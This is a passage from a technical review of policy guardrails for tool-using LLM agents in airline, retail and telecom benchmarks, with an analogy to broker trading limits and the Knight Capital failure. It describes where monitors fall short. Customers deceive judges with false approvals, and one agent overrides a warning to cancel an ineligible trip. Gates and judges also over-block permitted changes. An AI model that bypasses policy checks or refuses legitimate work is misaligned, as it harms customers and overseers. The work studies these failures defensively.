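The printed formulas are still looser than the airline's policy, which sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. They require the flight to be cancelled or delayed and the amount to be one of those two, but they don't connect the amount to the reason. The monitor would therefore allow an agent to pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

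Researchers also disagree about what the policy forbids. Zhang and colleagues turned the same policy into 16 rules, then dropped their ban on cancelling partly flown trips because the reference solutions to two tasks in an older version of the benchmark break it. In one task, an agent upgrades a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, which He and colleagues count as a violation. The version of this task that Zhang and colleagues used includes the same upgrade in its reference solution.

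### A cancellation plan with a missing step

A plan in Soteria is a graph. Its nodes are states, which represent stages of the procedure, and its edges are transitions, most of which call a tool. A transition can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before the agent may take that transition. The plan ends in an accepting state if it has completed the request and in a halting state if it can't safely continue.

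A customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. To keep the example short, He and colleagues assume that the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, although the full policy has other grounds, such as insurance. The model writes this plan:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | resv = Get-Resv(rid) | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | hrs = Hours-Diff(booking time, current time) | CHECK_RULES |
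| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | DONE |

DONE is the accepting state, and NOT_PERMITTED is the halting state. The plan handles the 24-hour rule correctly but never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

Soteria can examine the plan without running it. It works through the graph from the start and computes for each state s the symbolic state Σ(s), the formula for everything known at that point. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to the formula, and a guard adds its condition. Where several transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". Apart from the initial requirement of a valid reservation number, the result is

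Σ(CHECK_AGE) = Q(Get-Resv)

Σ(CHECK_RULES) = Q(Get-Resv) ∧ Q(Hours-Diff)

Σ(DO_CANCEL) = Q(Get-Resv) ∧ Q(Hours-Diff) ∧ hrs ≤ 24

Σ(NOT_PERMITTED) = Q(Get-Resv) ∧ Q(Hours-Diff) ∧ hrs > 24

Soteria passes the resulting proof tasks to Dafny, which must prove that the symbolic state at each call implies the tool's precondition, that the plan can reach every state, and that at least one guard holds at every branch. The last condition is easy to prove at CHECK_RULES because every number is either at most 24 or greater than 24.

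The proof that the plan never gets stuck is weaker than it sounds, because halting counts as a proper ending. A plan that books a new trip, fails to cancel the old one and then halts would pass. Ruling this out would require a postcondition that either both changes happen or neither does.

### The proof that fails, and the repair

The flown check concerns the history of calls, which the symbolic state doesn't record. Soteria therefore adds a "ghost state", a set of records that exists only for the proof. It has a step counter, a log for each tool that the specifications mention, and a map of which tool results each variable came from. On the path to DONE, the plan calls Get-Resv at step 0, Hours-Diff at step 1 and Cancel-Resv at step 2. With C for the log of cancellations and N for the log of calls to No-Flown, Dafny has to prove at the end of this path that

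∀i. 0 ≤ i < |C| ⇒ ∃j. 0 ≤ j < |N| ∧ N[j].step < C[i].step ∧ N[j].rid = C[i].rid ∧ N[j].result = true

C contains one entry, the cancellation at step 2. N is empty, so no j exists and the proof fails. The statement does hold on the path to NOT_PERMITTED, because C is empty there.

Soteria reports the failed specification to the model, which writes a new plan with a state called CHECK_FLOWN between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE. The new state calls No-Flown. The call alone isn't enough for the proof because the tool may return false, so the plan must continue towards the cancellation only if the result is true. With that guard, N has an entry from step 1 with the result true, the cancellation moves to step 3, and Dafny can prove the specification. The proof covers every reservation, including those whose passengers have flown, because for them the plan never reaches the cancellation.

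In the main experiments, the model had eight retries to repair a plan. If some specifications remained unproved, Soteria used the strongest partly verified plan and added a warning about those specifications to the agent's prompt.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and Dafny then relies on the sub-plan's contract without verifying its steps again. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them. Sub-plans also reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8.

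In a customer-service conversation, the model writes a new plan at every turn, so the proof covers only the current request. In the example of the two trips, planning helps only if the passenger mentions the old trip before the agent books the new one.

### Carrying out the plan

A language model also carries out the plan. Soteria shows it a worklist, a flowchart of the remaining steps that shrinks as results arrive. If Hours-Diff returns 26, the cancellation branch disappears and only the refusal remains.

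The worklist is advisory, so the agent may still propose any tool call. Suppose it skips No-Flown and proposes the cancellation. The monitor provisionally adds the call to the trace, finds no earlier No-Flown call for this reservation and blocks the cancellation. The agent receives the reason for the block and the worklist, which shows the missing step. It calls No-Flown, which returns true. It then proposes the cancellation again, and the monitor allows it. If the worklist offers no alternative, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning, as it would with Agent-C.

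A strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and allows only calls that the plan provides for at the current state. This makes it inflexible. If the customer also asks about reservation RES456 when the agent is about to cancel RES123, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though no rule forbids it and the normal mode allows it.

The monitor can't check every safety rule before a tool call. Some rules depend on the call's result, so the monitor evaluates them after the tool has run. Agent-C's language excludes such rules.

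### Reading a file back after writing it

The rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it comes from Toolathlon:

∀c : write_file. ∃c′ : read_file. c ≺ c′ ∧ path(c′) = path(c)

Blocking can't enforce this liveness property, so Soteria checks the plan for it. At the end of each path, Dafny checks that every write was followed by a read of the same file. If a path ends right after a write, the proof fails, and the model has to add the read to the plan before the agent changes any file.

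In the normal mode, the agent can still write the file and then stop, so for such rules the 100 percent conformance that He and colleagues report is measured, not guaranteed. The formula also doesn't require the agent to act on what it reads, so an agent complies even if it finds the file empty and ignores that.

However, the agents acted differently with Soteria. In the 43 Toolathlon tasks, Gemini 3 Flash wrote files 281 times and made 685 reads without a guardrail, compared with 62 writes and 658 reads with Soteria.

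### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. used 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks, with one attempt per task. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at the low setting, and in the customer-service tasks the same model also played the customer. These choices make the scores hard to compare with other published results.

Besides an agent without any guardrail, there were three systems for comparison. NeMo Guardrails is a framework from Nvidia, set up here so that the agent's own model judged each call against the written policy. Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) checks preconditions and invariants while the agent runs. The third was AgentSpec, with the Soteria specifications translated into its rule format. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, in percent:

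| Method | Airline raw completion | Airline task success | Airline conformance | Retail raw completion | Retail task success | Retail conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 64.0 | 52.0 | 82.0 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 87.7 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 70.0 | 54.0 | 82.0 | 43.0 | 38.6 | 86.8 |
| AgentSpec | 62.0 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 88.6 |
| ABC | 56.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 88.6 |
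| Soteria | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 100 |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, as judged by the specifications that its monitor enforces. AgentSpec's violations are puzzling, because a monitor that blocks every rule-breaking call should do equally well with the same rules. Translating the rules for AgentSpec probably lost some of their content.

Soteria also had the highest task success with every model. Here "best other" is the best of the four alternatives, including no guardrail:

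| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

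The largest gain was Opus's on the retail tasks, and little of it came from preventing violations. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 53.5 percent of these tasks and lost only seven points to broken rules. Preventing those violations alone would have brought its task success to 53.5 percent, far below the 90.4 percent it reached with Soteria. Its main problem was that it often failed to act. It made the required change in only 57 percent of the tasks that called for one, and it transferred 23 customers to a human employee. In one product exchange, it found the customer, the order and the product in 11 calls and then gave up. With Soteria, it completed the same exchange in 11 calls. A plan that named the next action evidently helped, though an unverified plan might have helped as much. He et al. tested unverified plans only on the airline tasks, and not with Opus.

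Opus and Haiku completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 13 of 43 tasks (30.2 percent), but only 5 of them without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 8 (18.6 percent), all within the rules. Haiku completed three fewer with Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini the same number, and Gemini one more. The drops for Opus and Haiku count against He and colleagues' conclusion that safety and utility need not be traded off. Many of the rules concern good habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and some users would rather have the 13 finished tasks than the 8 that follow every rule.

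### What the plan and the monitor contribute

To separate the effects, He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row below comes from the main experiment, and all figures are percentages:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini conformance | GPT-5.4-mini task success | Gemini 3 Flash conformance | Gemini 3 Flash task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no monitor | 64 | 34 | 58 | 28 |
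| Unverified plan | 74 | 44 | 54 | 32 |
| Verified plan | 80 | 46 | 56 | 32 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| The same with the monitor | 100 | 60 | 100 | 62 |

Verification raised GPT-5.4-mini's conformance from 74 to 80 percent, or three tasks out of 50, and Gemini's by one task. The monitor accounts for the rest of the gain in conformance. It also produced the largest rise in task success, ten points for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini. A verified plan without a monitor still leaves many violations because the agent strays from the plan. The experiment did not test a monitor with an unverified plan, so it doesn't show how much the proofs add once a monitor is in place.

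He and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, and the plan appeared to contribute less to task success. Over five runs, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. To save money, they allowed only three planning retries in these runs, five fewer than in the main experiment. Soteria's 60 percent in the main experiment may reflect the extra retries, a lucky run or both. Its conformance was again 100 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for AgentSpec.

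Zhang and colleagues tested a gate without a plan on the same airline domain. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the gate raised the share of successful attempts from 39 to 54 percent. With the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share rose from 73.0 to 75.5 percent, which could have been due to chance. The smaller model rarely proposed a forbidden call. It more typically put the wrong flight or passenger details in a permitted call, a mistake that eligibility rules can't catch.

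A gate alone can do well here because 24 of the 50 airline tasks require no change to the database. In one of them, the customer insists on cancelling a reservation that meets none of the conditions for cancellation. The gate blocked the cancellation, and the agent explained the conditions and passed the task. A block leaves the agent stuck only if it still has to do something else.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two gentler methods with Qwen3-235B. One added relevant facts, such as the age of a booking, to lookup results, along with notes on which changes the rules allowed. The other blocked a forbidden call the first time and returned a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Their success rates of 52 and 49 percent were statistically indistinguishable from the gate's 54. However, the agent made 26 forbidden changes without any help, 4 with the added facts, 8 with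 the warning and none with the gate. In one case, it overrode the warning and cancelled an ineligible trip as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed that a colleague had promised it. Good information may therefore explain much of the gain in success, but it didn't prevent every violation.

### Costs and limits

Planning at every turn is expensive. With Opus, an airline task cost 80 cents on average with Soteria and 32 cents without a guardrail, while a retail task cost 64 and 37 cents. Per successful task, the gap was smaller for the airline, at 90 versus 61 cents, and Soteria was cheaper for retail, at 71 versus 80 cents. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost four times as much with Soteria as without a guardrail, but still only 12.5 cents. Customers also have to wait for the plan, which took Opus a median of 2.7 seconds per turn and nearly 8 seconds in the slowest one percent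 of turns.

On Toolathlon, where tasks need only one plan, Soteria reduced Opus's cost from 97 to 43 cents per task. He and colleagues attribute this to fewer wasted steps. Some of the saving may also come from the agent abandoning tasks early, since it completed fewer tasks.

He and colleagues acknowledge that people must check the specifications manually and that the proofs rely on accurate tool contracts. Dafny and its solver support only some kinds of logic. They also may not finish a proof, so Soteria stops them after ten seconds per state. He and colleagues suggest reusing plans for similar requests to reduce costs.

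Plans also can't contain cycles, so a plan can't return to an earlier state and try again. A plan can leave a step to the language model, such as choosing a suitable flight, if the plan states a condition that the model's answer must satisfy. Dafny assumes the condition, and Soteria checks it when the answer arrives. If the condition is that each selected flight has enough seats for the party, the proof can rely on that, but it doesn't show that the customer would want those flights.

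## What 100 percent compliance measures in customer service

Agent-C and Soteria had perfect conformance with every model and in every domain. For Soteria, He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that its monitor enforces, and Kamath and colleagues appear to have done the same for Agent-C. Under this method, a working gate always gets a perfect score on any rule that blocking can enforce, because the gate stops every call that would break a formula and the scorer then searches the trace for calls that broke one.

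Let P be the written policy and F the set of formulas that somebody wrote to express it. The researchers measured

share of runs that satisfy F

but an airline wants to know

share of runs that satisfy P

If F lacks a rule, the gate doesn't enforce it and the scorer doesn't check for it. If F is empty, the gate blocks nothing, the scorer finds no violations, and any agent has 100 percent conformance. In a less extreme case, an agent that pays the cancellation rate for a delay counts as fully compliant under Soteria's loose compensation formula.

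The score is still useful as a software test, because it would probably fall below 100 percent if some calls bypassed the gate or if the gate misread an argument. The same formulas also measure how well agents without a gate comply, though only with the rules in F. But the score can't reveal a bad translation. He and colleagues corrected some specifications and added others while auditing their results, and the gate would also have scored 100 percent with the earlier versions in both the monitor and the scorer.

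### Rules that depend on the conversation

He and colleagues wrote specifications only for rules about changes to data, and only where the tool trace shows whether the agent followed them. To see how much of a policy this leaves out, one can use the list of 43 requirements that Kang and colleagues drew up from the airline policy for PolicyGuard. They sorted the list into requirements that a program can check from the proposed call alone and requirements that need more. Splitting the second group again gives three kinds:

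| What the checker has to read | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed call | 14 | A reservation has at most five passengers |
| Results of earlier lookups | 10 | The cabin can't change once the passenger has flown part of the trip |
| The conversation, sometimes with lookups | 19 | The customer has explicitly agreed to the change |

Agent-C and Soteria can read earlier results, so they can cover the requirements in the first two rows, but not the 19 in the third row, which make up 44 percent of the list. At least two of those 19 need no interpretation, such as the rule that the agent makes only one tool call at a time. A program with access to the messages could check those exactly.

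Most of the other rules depend on what somebody meant. The policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change, and the customer gives it in a message. It forbids the agent to offer compensation to a customer who hasn't asked for it, and the agent can make an offer without calling a tool. Travel insurance covers a cancellation for some reasons but not others, and only the customer knows the reason. If a tool has a field for the reason, the model fills it in, so a gate that checks the field relies on the model.

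Kang and colleagues show that no amount of computation can make up for the missing conversation. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies given both. A checker that sees only A has to estimate this probability from the call. Its lowest possible mean squared error is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the extra error from not seeing it. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a clear "yes" and the other half don't. A checker given only the call can do no better than assign each one a 50 percent probability of following a "yes", which gives an error of 0.25. A perfect reader of the conversation would have an error of zero. The same argument applies to a gate that has access to every earlier tool call but none of the messages.

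### PolicyGuard and ToolGuard

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a system by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) that turns a company policy into Python functions. These functions run before each call that would change data, and they can look up facts in the database. The PolicyGuard paper states that the functions receive no conversation history, but PolicyGuide, by the same researchers, states that ToolGuard can use it. The limit may therefore apply only to the version they tested.

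PolicyGuard's judge gets the conversation, the policy, and a checklist for the tool in question. A language model writes the checklists in advance, and they contain some errors, which is one reason the judge also needs the original policy. The judge is instructed to trust only facts that a tool result confirms. In the main test, the judge and the agent were always the same model.

The test used τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks with four attempts at each. In 24 tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, and in 26 it should make a change. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four attempts:

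| Agent | Refusal, no guard | Refusal, ToolGuard | Refusal, PolicyGuard | Action, no guard | Action, ToolGuard | Action, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 19 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

ToolGuard improved refusals but reduced Claude's successful action tasks from 13 to five. It blocked 71 to 79 percent of the changes the agents proposed, compared with 37 to 58 percent for PolicyGuard. ToolGuard's error messages are also fixed, whereas PolicyGuard's identify the missing step. PolicyGuard's gain came almost entirely from refusals, and the difference of two action tasks could easily be chance.

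This result depended on the conversation. When Kang and colleagues removed the messages from a version of PolicyGuard that has the policy but no checklist, all 104 of its runs on the action tasks failed. With the messages, 26 percent of runs succeeded.

PolicyGuard's 24 out of 24 is another perfect score, but this one isn't circular, because the benchmark does the scoring. By the 3/n rule, though, 24 tasks without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 12 percent. The benchmark also scores the outcome, which can be right even when the judge is wrong. In one run, the judge accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference. In another, it accepted a flight that didn't exist. The booking tools rejected both calls, so the database didn't change and the agent got full marks.

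The score also fell when customers tried to deceive the agent. With GPT-5.4, the agent with PolicyGuard completed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks when the customer claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request, compared with 18 without a guard. It completed 23, compared with 17, when the customer claimed to have gone through the required steps earlier, and 22, compared with 16, when a false approval appeared in the tool results.

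The judge also blocked changes it should have allowed. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and Gemini's judge blocked the change because the answer wasn't literally "yes". The agent passed that task in one of four attempts with PolicyGuard and in all four without it.

### FORGE: exact rules with keyword searches

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a gate called FORGE that can use the conversation without asking a language model. They first presented it in February 2026 under the name PCAS. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. The known facts include the messages, tool calls and results so far. On a finite set of facts, Datalog always reaches a definite answer, whereas an SMT solver may give up. One of the airline rules blocks a booking that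 includes checked bags if the customer hasn't asked for any. In simplified notation, for a proposed call a, it is

block(a) ⇐ booking(a) ∧ bags(a) > 0 ∧ ¬bags_requested

The last condition depends on a helper, a small function that has to find such a request in the customer's messages. Kang and colleagues found that the helpers in the airline policy published for PCAS searched for words from hand-made lists. A customer who says "I'll have two suitcases with me" may not use any word on the list. FORGE guarantees that no booking with bags goes through unless the helper finds a request, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how accurately the helper detects requests.

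The airline consent rule is looser still. It accepts a confirmation anywhere in the messages before the call, even one about a different reservation, so a customer's agreement to one change also satisfies the rule for the next. The retail rule is stricter and accepts an earlier confirmation only if it matches the order and the details of the call.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four attempts per task, this makes 1,968 runs with the gate and 1,968 without it, or 656 per model in each condition. The gate blocked 246 calls in 199 runs. Some of them fall into more than one category:

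| Reason for the block | Calls |
|---|---|
| Missing login, lookup or consent | 85 |
| Ineligible change, or a reason that the customer didn't give | 71 |
| Unrequested service, wrong charge or wrong refund | 71 |
| Item list with unchanged or missing items | 27 |
| Change to an order that an earlier change had locked | 15 |

The blocked actions included 42 ineligible flight cancellations, 22 attempts to add bags that nobody had requested and 24 retail refunds to the wrong destination. The agent still completed the task in 160 of the 199 runs.

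Average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for the shop. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose from 58.0 to 67.3 percent for the airline and from 71.9 to 74.6 percent for the shop. These figures come from the benchmark's scorer, which doesn't use FORGE's rules, so they are better evidence than a conformance score.

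The airline gain also occurred in the cases where the gate blocked calls, as one would expect. The gate blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and success in these rose from 38.6 to 69.7 percent. In the other 117, success was 84.8 percent both with and without the gate. Results for single models are much noisier. Gemini completed 38 airline tasks in all four attempts without the gate and only 34 with it, but the whole drop occurred in tasks where the gate had blocked nothing.

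FORGE's keyword searches are also much faster than PolicyGuard's LLM judge. With 32 agents running at once, the FORGE server took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to decide on a call, or 0.72 milliseconds including communication with the agent. A PolicyGuard check with GPT-5.4 took a median of 7.9 seconds. However, a keyword search can miss what the customer meant.

### Guiding a whole procedure

A guard that waits for a proposed change does little good if the agent makes a mistake before proposing one. This happens often in τ²-bench's telecom domain, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check whether it worked. *PolicyGuide* (Kang et al.) reports that 54 percent of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5 percent for the airline and retail policies. Many of these steps involve no change by the agent, so the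 guard has nothing to block.

PolicyGuide uses a flowchart of the permitted procedure, which a language model draws up once for each policy. Before the agent answers a message, a second model locates each of the customer's open requests on the flowchart. It moves forward through the steps that the conversation and the tool results show to be complete, stops at the first one that isn't, and tells the agent to do that next. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts was:

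| | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

In the telecom tasks that required action, the agent's successes rose from 3 to 39 out of 71. Both the flowchart and the second model were necessary. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the agent completed 25 percent without help and 32.5 percent with the flowchart in its own prompt. It completed 35 percent with a second model that had the written policy instead of the flowchart, and 67.5 percent with full PolicyGuide.

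This improves success but is not a guarantee, because a language model decides which steps are complete and the agent can ignore the advice. PolicyGuide passed 22 of the airline's 24 refusal tasks, while PolicyGuard passed all 24. Soteria also guides the agent through a procedure, but it proves properties of the plan and keeps a binding gate. PolicyGuide's flowcharts and a gate such as FORGE address different failures, so they would be worth testing together.

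### Scores that don't come from the gate

The benchmark's scorer is independent of the gate, but it misses violations that leave the final database correct. Palumbo and colleagues searched the 1,368 retail runs without FORGE for two kinds of such violations. In 17 runs, the agent opened product information before identifying the customer, and 13 of these runs got full marks. In 11 runs, the agent changed an order's address after changing its items, and 9 of these got full marks.

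A third rule, in both the airline and retail policies, allows only one tool call at a time. Neither the scorer nor FORGE's policy checks this, although a program could do so easily. The airline agents broke the rule in 34.5 percent of the turns in which they used tools without FORGE, and 34.0 percent with it.

Researchers often use a language-model judge to score rules about the conversation, so the judge must be tested too. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, built a flight-booking environment with 20 policies. They wrote exact checks for 16 and used a judge for the other four, which covered whether the agent got explicit confirmation, leaked internal prices, mentioned premium options, and suggested a round trip. Two of the researchers then labeled 208 of the judge's cases by hand. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge's labels matched theirs in only 39.6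 percent of cases, and it was wrong every time it reported a missing confirmation.

This shows that a compliance score from a judge means little until somebody has compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones. PolicyGuard's judge isn't necessarily as bad, since the task and the prompt were different.

Another approach is to audit finished runs for skipped steps. Near-Miss, a method by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), looks for runs in which the agent reached the right result without a lookup that the policy required. Kang and colleagues adapted it in the PolicyGuard study and calculated the share of completed changes that came after a skipped lookup, using the airline's action tasks:

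| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard refused correctly in all 24 refusal tasks, but in the other tasks it skipped a required lookup before more than a quarter of its changes. The benchmark's scorer misses a skipped lookup when the change turns out to be right anyway. Skipping a lookup does harm when the lookup would have revealed a problem.

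### Generating tests with a solver

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates compliance tests from a company's manual and a list of its tools. A language model picks out a passage, invents a scenario and writes checks on the trace. In the paper's running example, the manual covers buying office hardware. If an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock, one check forbids a purchase order.

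Since the model may write bad checks, it also produces a second description of the same passage, without using the first. This "world model" lists what must be true before each tool call and what the call changes. Z3 then looks for a trace of up to 16 calls that satisfies

all checks ∧ ¬(required conditions in the world model)

Z3 searches for traces that pass the checks but contain a call that the world model forbids, which means that either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. It also searches for traces that the world model permits but exactly one check rejects. A language model selects whether to repair the checks or the world model, and the search starts again. The final collection contains 285 of the 703 generated tests, across six domains that include the three in τ²-bench.

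The two descriptions are not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 wrote both and could misread a passage the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected the tests that had passed and found no case of this. They also state that the method doesn't certify compliance with the original manual and can miss errors that appear only in traces of more than 16 calls. The checks cover tool calls, so they don't test rules about what the agent tells the customer.

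Anand and colleagues tested six models without a gate, and none reached very high compliance. In 76 percent of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent had left out a call that the check required or referred to. A gate can't supply a missing call, so agents with a gate could also fail many of these tests. This makes the tests more informative than a score based on the gate's own formulas.

### An independent test of a gate

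An independent test would start from the written policy. People who haven't seen the formulas would break the policy into separate requirements, as Kang and colleagues did, and decide what counts as a violation of each. The developers would then report how many of the requirements their gate covers. For the airline, a gate that reads only tool calls and results could cover at most 24 of 43, and a buyer would learn much more from "100 percent conformance on 24 of 43 requirements" than from "100 percent".

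Each requirement then needs at least two test cases that differ in a single fact, one that the policy allows and one that it forbids. For the refund rule, one case could send the refund to a gift card in the customer's profile and the other to a stranger's gift card. A gate with Agent-C's condition would allow both refunds, which would show that the formula is too loose. The allowed case is just as important, because a gate that blocks everything handles every forbidden case correctly. For each requirement, the results should report how often the gate allows forbidden actions and how often it blocks allowed ones. Where a rule depends on the conversation, people have to label at least a sample of the transcripts.

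Tests with scripted customers can miss many violations. Mishra and colleagues trained a small language model to play customers who provoke violations, and ran it against a larger agent that had no gate. When exact checks scored the conversations, the trained customers exposed violations of 11 of the 20 policies, while a fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of one. The scripts did equally well only when an expert had specified in advance what would trigger each violation. Even the trained customers rarely got the agent as far as a booking, so booking rules went mostly untested. A test of a gate could avoid this problem by sending forbidden calls to the gate directly, without waiting for an agent to propose them.

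The testers should also delete a rule from the gate, such as the flown-flight rule, and run the test again. If the scorer uses the gate's own formulas, conformance stays at 100 percent. In an independent test, the number of violations should rise. If it doesn't, no test case covers the deleted rule.

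## A trading agent: hard limits under the US market access rule

A trading agent's most important limits are comparisons between numbers, so a gate can check them exactly, unlike the hardest-to-check customer-service rules, which depend on what somebody said or meant. US law has for years required brokers to run such checks automatically before orders reach a stock exchange. The law wasn't written with language models in mind, but it covers orders from an AI agent as well as those from a person or an ordinary program.

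### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, on November 3, 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue. Some of them were letting customers trade under the broker's identifier without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which contains the rule and the reasons for it, cites an estimate that such "naked" access made up 38 percent of daily US stock trading. The SEC also calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send $720 million worth of orders in two minutes.

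The rule's requirements differ in how well a program can check them:

| The broker must | What the check needs |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold | A running total of orders |
| Reject orders with an implausible price or size | The current market price and a limit that the broker chooses |
| Reject orders that look like duplicates | Recent orders and a guess at the customer's intention |
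| Reject orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade | A list |
| Watch for manipulation and fraud | Human or statistical judgment, usually after the trade |

A check for duplicates can't be exact, because some customers want to place the same order twice. The SEC expects a more tolerant check for a high-frequency trader than for a private investor.

The controls must be "reasonably designed" to achieve these aims. The SEC left the details to each broker, so the rule doesn't require a mathematical guarantee. But the credit and capital checks must run automatically and reject any order that fails them before it is sent to the market.

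The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from another company that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC didn't want customers to police themselves. The one exception lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

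### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about ten percent of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The router divided a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent had been filled.

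In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

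Before the market opened, an internal system sent the staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, the staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused them to run Power Peg as well.

Most of Knight's checks against erroneous orders came before the router. They inspected the parent orders, which were fine, but the router then created millions of child orders that no adequate check examined. In an agent, this would be called a failure of complete mediation. The router had its own price limit, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. According to the SEC, Knight also lacked a simple control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A trading agent could fail in the same way if a gate approved its request to sell 50,000 shares and a faulty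 router behind the gate then repeated the sale a hundred times.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. The unwanted positions piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after execution and relied on people to notice a problem. It didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

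Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which had applied to Knight since July 2011. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that fault but didn't consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

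### A cap of $10 million a day

Suppose a firm limits an agent to $5 million per order and $10 million a day. The agent proposes three purchases of $4.9 million each. Each passes the per-order check, so a gate that checks each call separately would allow $14.7 million of trades.

To enforce the daily cap, the gate needs two amounts. E is the value of the trades executed so far today, and R is the value reserved for orders that are on their way or waiting at an exchange. In millions of dollars, the gate approves a new order of value v only if

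v ≤ 5 ∧ E + R + v ≤ 10

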